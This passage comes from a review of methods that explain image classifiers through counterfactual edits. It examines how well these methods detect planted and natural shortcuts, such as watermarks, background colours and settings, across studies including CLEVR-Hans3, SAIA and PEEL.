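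*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) works without source images. It adjusts written prompts until an image generator produces pictures that the classifier responds to strongly, and a language model then describes what the pictures have in common. This is useful when the training data is unavailable. But the pictures have no originals for comparison, so a feature they all share might be a cue the classifier uses or just something the generator often produces.

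## Tests on classifiers with a planted bias

Nobody knows for certain why a classifier calls a room a "computer room", so researchers can't fully check an explanation based on edit counts. If they plant a bias, for example by adding a watermark to one class of training photographs, they know the right answer and can count the method's hits, misses and false alarms (cues it reports but the classifier doesn't use).

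Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the classifier will learn to rely on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore measured the reliance directly. They took images that lacked the cue and that the classifier had not assigned to the class associated with it, added the cue, and recorded how often the predicted label changed to that class. They called a model biased if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class. The normal models are needed for comparison, because a method that reports a watermark for both kinds of model can't show which ones rely on it.

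### Grey cubes and metal spheres

Filandrianos and colleagues tested their importance score on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-drawn scenes with two planted shortcuts. They trained a ResNet-34 classifier, which reached 99 percent accuracy on validation images containing the same shortcuts. In the test images, the colour of the large cube and the material of the small sphere were random. The last column gives the F1 score on those images, which is close to 1 only if the classifier finds most members of a class and rarely mislabels other images as that class.

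| Class | Rule | Shortcut in the training images | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Large cube and large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | 0.27 |
| 1 | Small metal cube and small sphere | The small sphere is always metal | 0.54 |
| 2 | Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | None | 0.92 |

The researchers took the test images that the classifier had put in class 1 and computed the edits towards class 0. The top three insertions were "grey", "grey large cube" and "grey large" (a large grey object of any shape). Greyness is not part of the rule for class 0, so the method clearly detected the planted bias.

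It is also stronger evidence than the comparison of bedrooms and kitchens, although the method is the same. The objects in these scenes are randomly given one of eight colours, so if the classifier ignored colour, only about one in eight of the large cubes in the images it put in class 0 should be grey. An excess of grey cubes therefore has to come from the classifier. The contents of the bedrooms and kitchens were not randomised, so a difference between them could come from the rooms themselves.

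The paper says that the method detected the "biases", but it doesn't show this for the metal sphere. The two published charts cover edits from class 1 to class 0 and from class 1 to class 2. Edits towards class 1 would be a better test, because "small metal sphere" should rank high among the insertions. The edits towards class 2 mostly removed small things, metal things and cubes, but class 1 contains a small metal cube by definition, so an unbiased classifier could have produced the same result.

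The F1 of 0.54 doesn't prove that the classifier learned the second shortcut either. When the classifier rejects a class 0 image because the cube isn't grey, it has to put the image in another class, and each one it puts in class 1 lowers that class's F1 too. The test therefore shows that the method found one planted shortcut, but the other remains untested. For class 2, which had no shortcut, the top insertions were blue, yellow, sphere and combinations with "large". These matched the class's rule, so there was no obvious false alarm.

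### Coloured digits and biased actions

Hinns and Martens planted an even simpler shortcut by giving each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own background colour. To build the Counterfactual Frequency table, they used a short program that selected the most common colour in each image and changed it to the next digit's colour. The table lists "background" at 100 percent for all ten digits.

If that figure is the share of label changes, no other result was possible, because the program could edit only the background. If it is the share of images, it shows that a new background colour always changed the label. The new labels are more informative. In one example, the classifier labelled a 4 as "5" when the background had the colour that belonged to 5. If the edit had only disturbed the classifier, it could have output any of the nine other digits. The method could have given a wrong answer if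 the program had also been able to edit the digit, which would have made this a better test.

The Biased Action Recognition collection is harder. Its training photographs show six actions, each in a typical setting, and the test photographs show the same actions elsewhere. Hinns and Martens trained a simple network that classified 99.43 percent of the training photographs correctly and 21.41 percent of the test photographs, where guessing would give about 17 percent. They then blurred one part of each training photograph at a time. A later paper, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025), lists the settings and the size of each class.

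| Action | Planted setting | Training photographs | Parts that most often changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Rock wall | 326 | Rock (46.2% of label changes), tree (11.7%), dirt (6.7%) |
| Diving | Underwater | 520 | Water (2 changes), teddy bear (1), grass (1) |
| Fishing | Water surface | 163 | Sea (6), river (5), tree (4) |
| Pole vaulting | Sky | 279 | Person (7), sky (5), tree (3) |
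| Racing | Road | 336 | Car (49), motorcycle (24), truck (18) |
| Throwing | Playing field | 317 | Person (85) |

Rock caused about four times as many label changes as trees did, and Hinns and Martens conclude that the table reveals the climbing shortcut even without the test photographs. The results for the other classes are much less convincing. Blurring water changed the label only twice in 520 diving photographs. For racing and throwing, the leading parts are vehicles and people, which are a sensible basis for the label, and do not include roads or playing fields.

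The network may not have relied on those settings, or the edits may have failed to remove them, since water looks much the same after blurring. The network had also nearly memorised the photographs, so many of its predictions may have been too confident for one edit to change. The low test accuracy doesn't show that the network relied on the settings, because a simple network trained on about 1,900 photographs would probably do badly on new ones even without a shortcut.

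### A watermark on one horse in ten

Most of these shortcuts affected every training image in a class. In their test with horses and zebras, Hinns and Martens watermarked only 10 percent of the horse photographs, or 5 percent of the whole collection. The classifier labeled about 95 percent of both training and test images correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the shortcut.

Watermarks ranked last by share of all images but first by conditional label-change rate, at 24.5 percent, so an analyst would have needed to look at the conditional rate to notice them. The analyst would also have had to ask the segmentation program for "watermark", which Hinns and Martens did because they had planted the watermarks.

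Even with the right denominator and the right word, the numbers do not single out the watermark. Banners had a rate of 23.8 percent, rocks 21.7 percent and sand 21.2 percent. The counts behind these rates also appear to be small. The paper divides the label changes for watermarks among the four corners of the picture, at 29.6, 25.9, 22.2 and 22.2 percent, which fits 8, 7, 6 and 6 changes out of 27. With a rate of 24.5 percent, that implies about 110 watermarks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 33 percent. The rate for banners would fit 5 label changes out of 21, which allows a range of about 11 to 45 percent. (Hinns and Martens mention a slight skew towards the left of the picture, but 15 changes on the left and 12 on the right could easily be chance.)

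An analyst can't tell from the table whether somebody planted the watermark or the banner. The analyst might still suspect the watermark because it isn't part of a horse, but the same is true of the banner.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people can find a false cue without being told about it. They asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants received heat maps, TCAV scores, a list of influential training images or no explanation. The researchers split them randomly into two groups and told only one about the possible false cues. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the bias. In the informed group, only TCAV helped, and only when the cue was visible.

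The study did not include counted edits, but a similar problem seems likely for them because TCAV also scores named concepts. In contrast to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective*, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown, and it proposes another way to compare them.

### How common does a shortcut have to be?

In their 2025 paper, Hinns and Martens varied the share of zebra photographs with a watermark and trained a separate network for each share. They used a Segment Attribution Table, which, unlike their earlier tables, needs no edits. It averages the heat-map values inside each named part of an image, so it combines heat maps by content instead of position. They criticise the earlier tables for giving no explanation when no edit changes the label, for needing a lot of computation, and for using simple edits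 such as blurring, which often work poorly with large modern models.

The watermark stood out once about 15 percent of the zebra photographs had one. Adding watermarks to all the test images had little effect on accuracy until the share passed 25 percent. With the strongest shortcut, accuracy differed by 50 percentage points between the clean and watermarked images, because the network classified every animal with a watermark as a zebra and every other animal as a horse.

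The new table therefore detected an influence that was still too weak to change many labels. But detection was easier than it would be in practice, because every image used for the table had a watermark and "watermark" was one of the 12 parts the program looked for. Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps can suggest reliance on a cue that a normal model ignores. The new table doesn't seem to flag every watermark, since it showed no clear signal below 15 percent.

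*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern with another method. When the researchers added a patch to more of the training photographs of dogs, the network mistook more patched ships for dogs, and the method attributed more of the network's decision to the patch.

### A benchmark of 130 models

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger test, with 130 models and 18 kinds of bias. Each model's bias comes from a fixed rule rather than from training. The model combines a program that detects an object, such as a bench, with one that checks for a condition, such as a beach. If the condition is missing, the model lowers the object's score by a set amount.

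Their method, SAIA, is an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It proposes a cue, generates or edits images to test it, and writes down a conclusion. It then checks the conclusion on ten new images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the two groups' scores are too close, it uses the results to start another round, up to ten rounds in total.

The researchers compared SAIA with three alternatives: a similar agent without the final check (MAIA), the best of ten such agents, and a method that describes the highest-scoring images without running experiments. A language model judged which description was closer to the planted bias. When the bias was strong, it chose SAIA's description 59 to 62 percent of the time. This is a modest advantage over an even split, and it doesn't show how often SAIA was right.

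Li and colleagues do report detection rates for ten additional models with two cues each:

| The model gives a full score if it finds | Agent | Found both cues | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues (5 models) | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both cues (5 models) | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either cue (5 models) | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either cue (5 models) | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Five models of each kind are too few to estimate rates precisely, but SAIA clearly had difficulty with cues that can replace each other. For example, one model gave a full score to benches that were either wooden or on a beach, but SAIA concluded that the model preferred traditional park benches in natural settings.

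SAIA's descriptions were also less accurate for biases that go against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's expectations limit the explanations it considers, which is a serious weakness in a search for biases that nobody suspects. The results for ordinary biases may somewhat overstate SAIA's accuracy, because the agent's instructions gave preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on a beach as examples of bias, and the benchmark includes biases towards white objects and beach settings.

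### Several shortcuts at once

Real training data can contain many shortcuts that predict the same label. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) planted four in photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95 percent of the time. Alavi's method, PEEL, measures how far each type of edit moves the classifier's score and compares this with the effect of edits that should be irrelevant. It found all four shortcuts in every training run.

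Alavi then planted eight shortcuts. A test based on label changes found none of them in three of the five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight. In Alavi's simplified mathematical model, a cue with weight *s* adds *s* to the score when it supports the label and subtracts *s* when it opposes it. Reversing the cue therefore moves the score by 2*s*, but changes the label only if the cue outweighs all the other evidence combined. As with the bed and the wardrobe, the remaining cues usually keep the label from changing, so a Counterfactual Frequency table based on single edits could be almost empty.

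Alavi also counted false alarms, using placebo edits that replace something with another example of the same kind, such as one land background with another. With simple pixel changes as the baseline, PEEL wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos as shortcuts. It confirmed none when placebo edits were the baseline, but Alavi introduced that baseline only after noticing the problem. Hinns and Martens had no control of this kind when they turned water into grass, so their test could be misleading in the same way.

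Another version of PEEL uses the classifier's mistakes to propose shortcuts. It identified the background in Waterbirds, a collection where most water birds appear over water, and gender in a test where the label "blond" was linked to women. Alavi fixed the scoring rules in advance. One run succeeded on four of five collections with lenient word matching and on two with strict matching, which mostly rejected plurals.

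For some collections, the program could choose from a ready-made set of edits that included the right ones. When an image generator had to make the edits, only 14 to 43 percent of those that passed the automatic check changed the background to the other type. A method can therefore identify the right cue but lack a usable edit to test it.

### From planted biases to natural ones

Most of these tests plant one strong cue that is easy to name. Finding it shows that a method can work under those conditions, but the detection rate for natural biases is probably lower. Adebayo and colleagues found a blurred background harder to detect than a text tag or stripes, even when they knew what to look for. In an example from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a generator meant to produce a smiling face left the mouth unchanged and made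 a watermark more opaque. Comparing lists of the objects in the two images would record no edit, because the watermark is in both.

Li and colleagues also used SAIA on two widely used models without planted biases. According to SAIA, the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In real photographs, pedestrians scored 0.49 on average with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. SAIA's other finding was that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, but teachers scored 0.25 on average with a classroom and 0.23 without one. The difference for pedestrians is large, but people away from crosswalks may also be smaller in the picture or partly hidden, which could lower their scores. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a better test.

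The most encouraging natural example is a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Their program ranks 6,144 properties, learned from unlabeled images, by how many generated edits to each property change the classifier's label. An edit counts only if it also measurably changes the intended property.

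The top property was automatically named "bin" but turned out to be the shape of the car body, which is a legitimate cue. Rail tracks, with 40 label changes, and graffiti ranked below it. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a false cue for freight cars, so the ranking found a natural bias that was independently known. This is only one such bias, and nobody knows how many others the ranking missed.

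The tracks were a new finding, but their name was misleading, because the edited images showed that the property was a central view down a receding track rather than rails in any position. When Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier to rely less on this view, its average error across images with and without the view fell from 3.6 to 2.8 percent.
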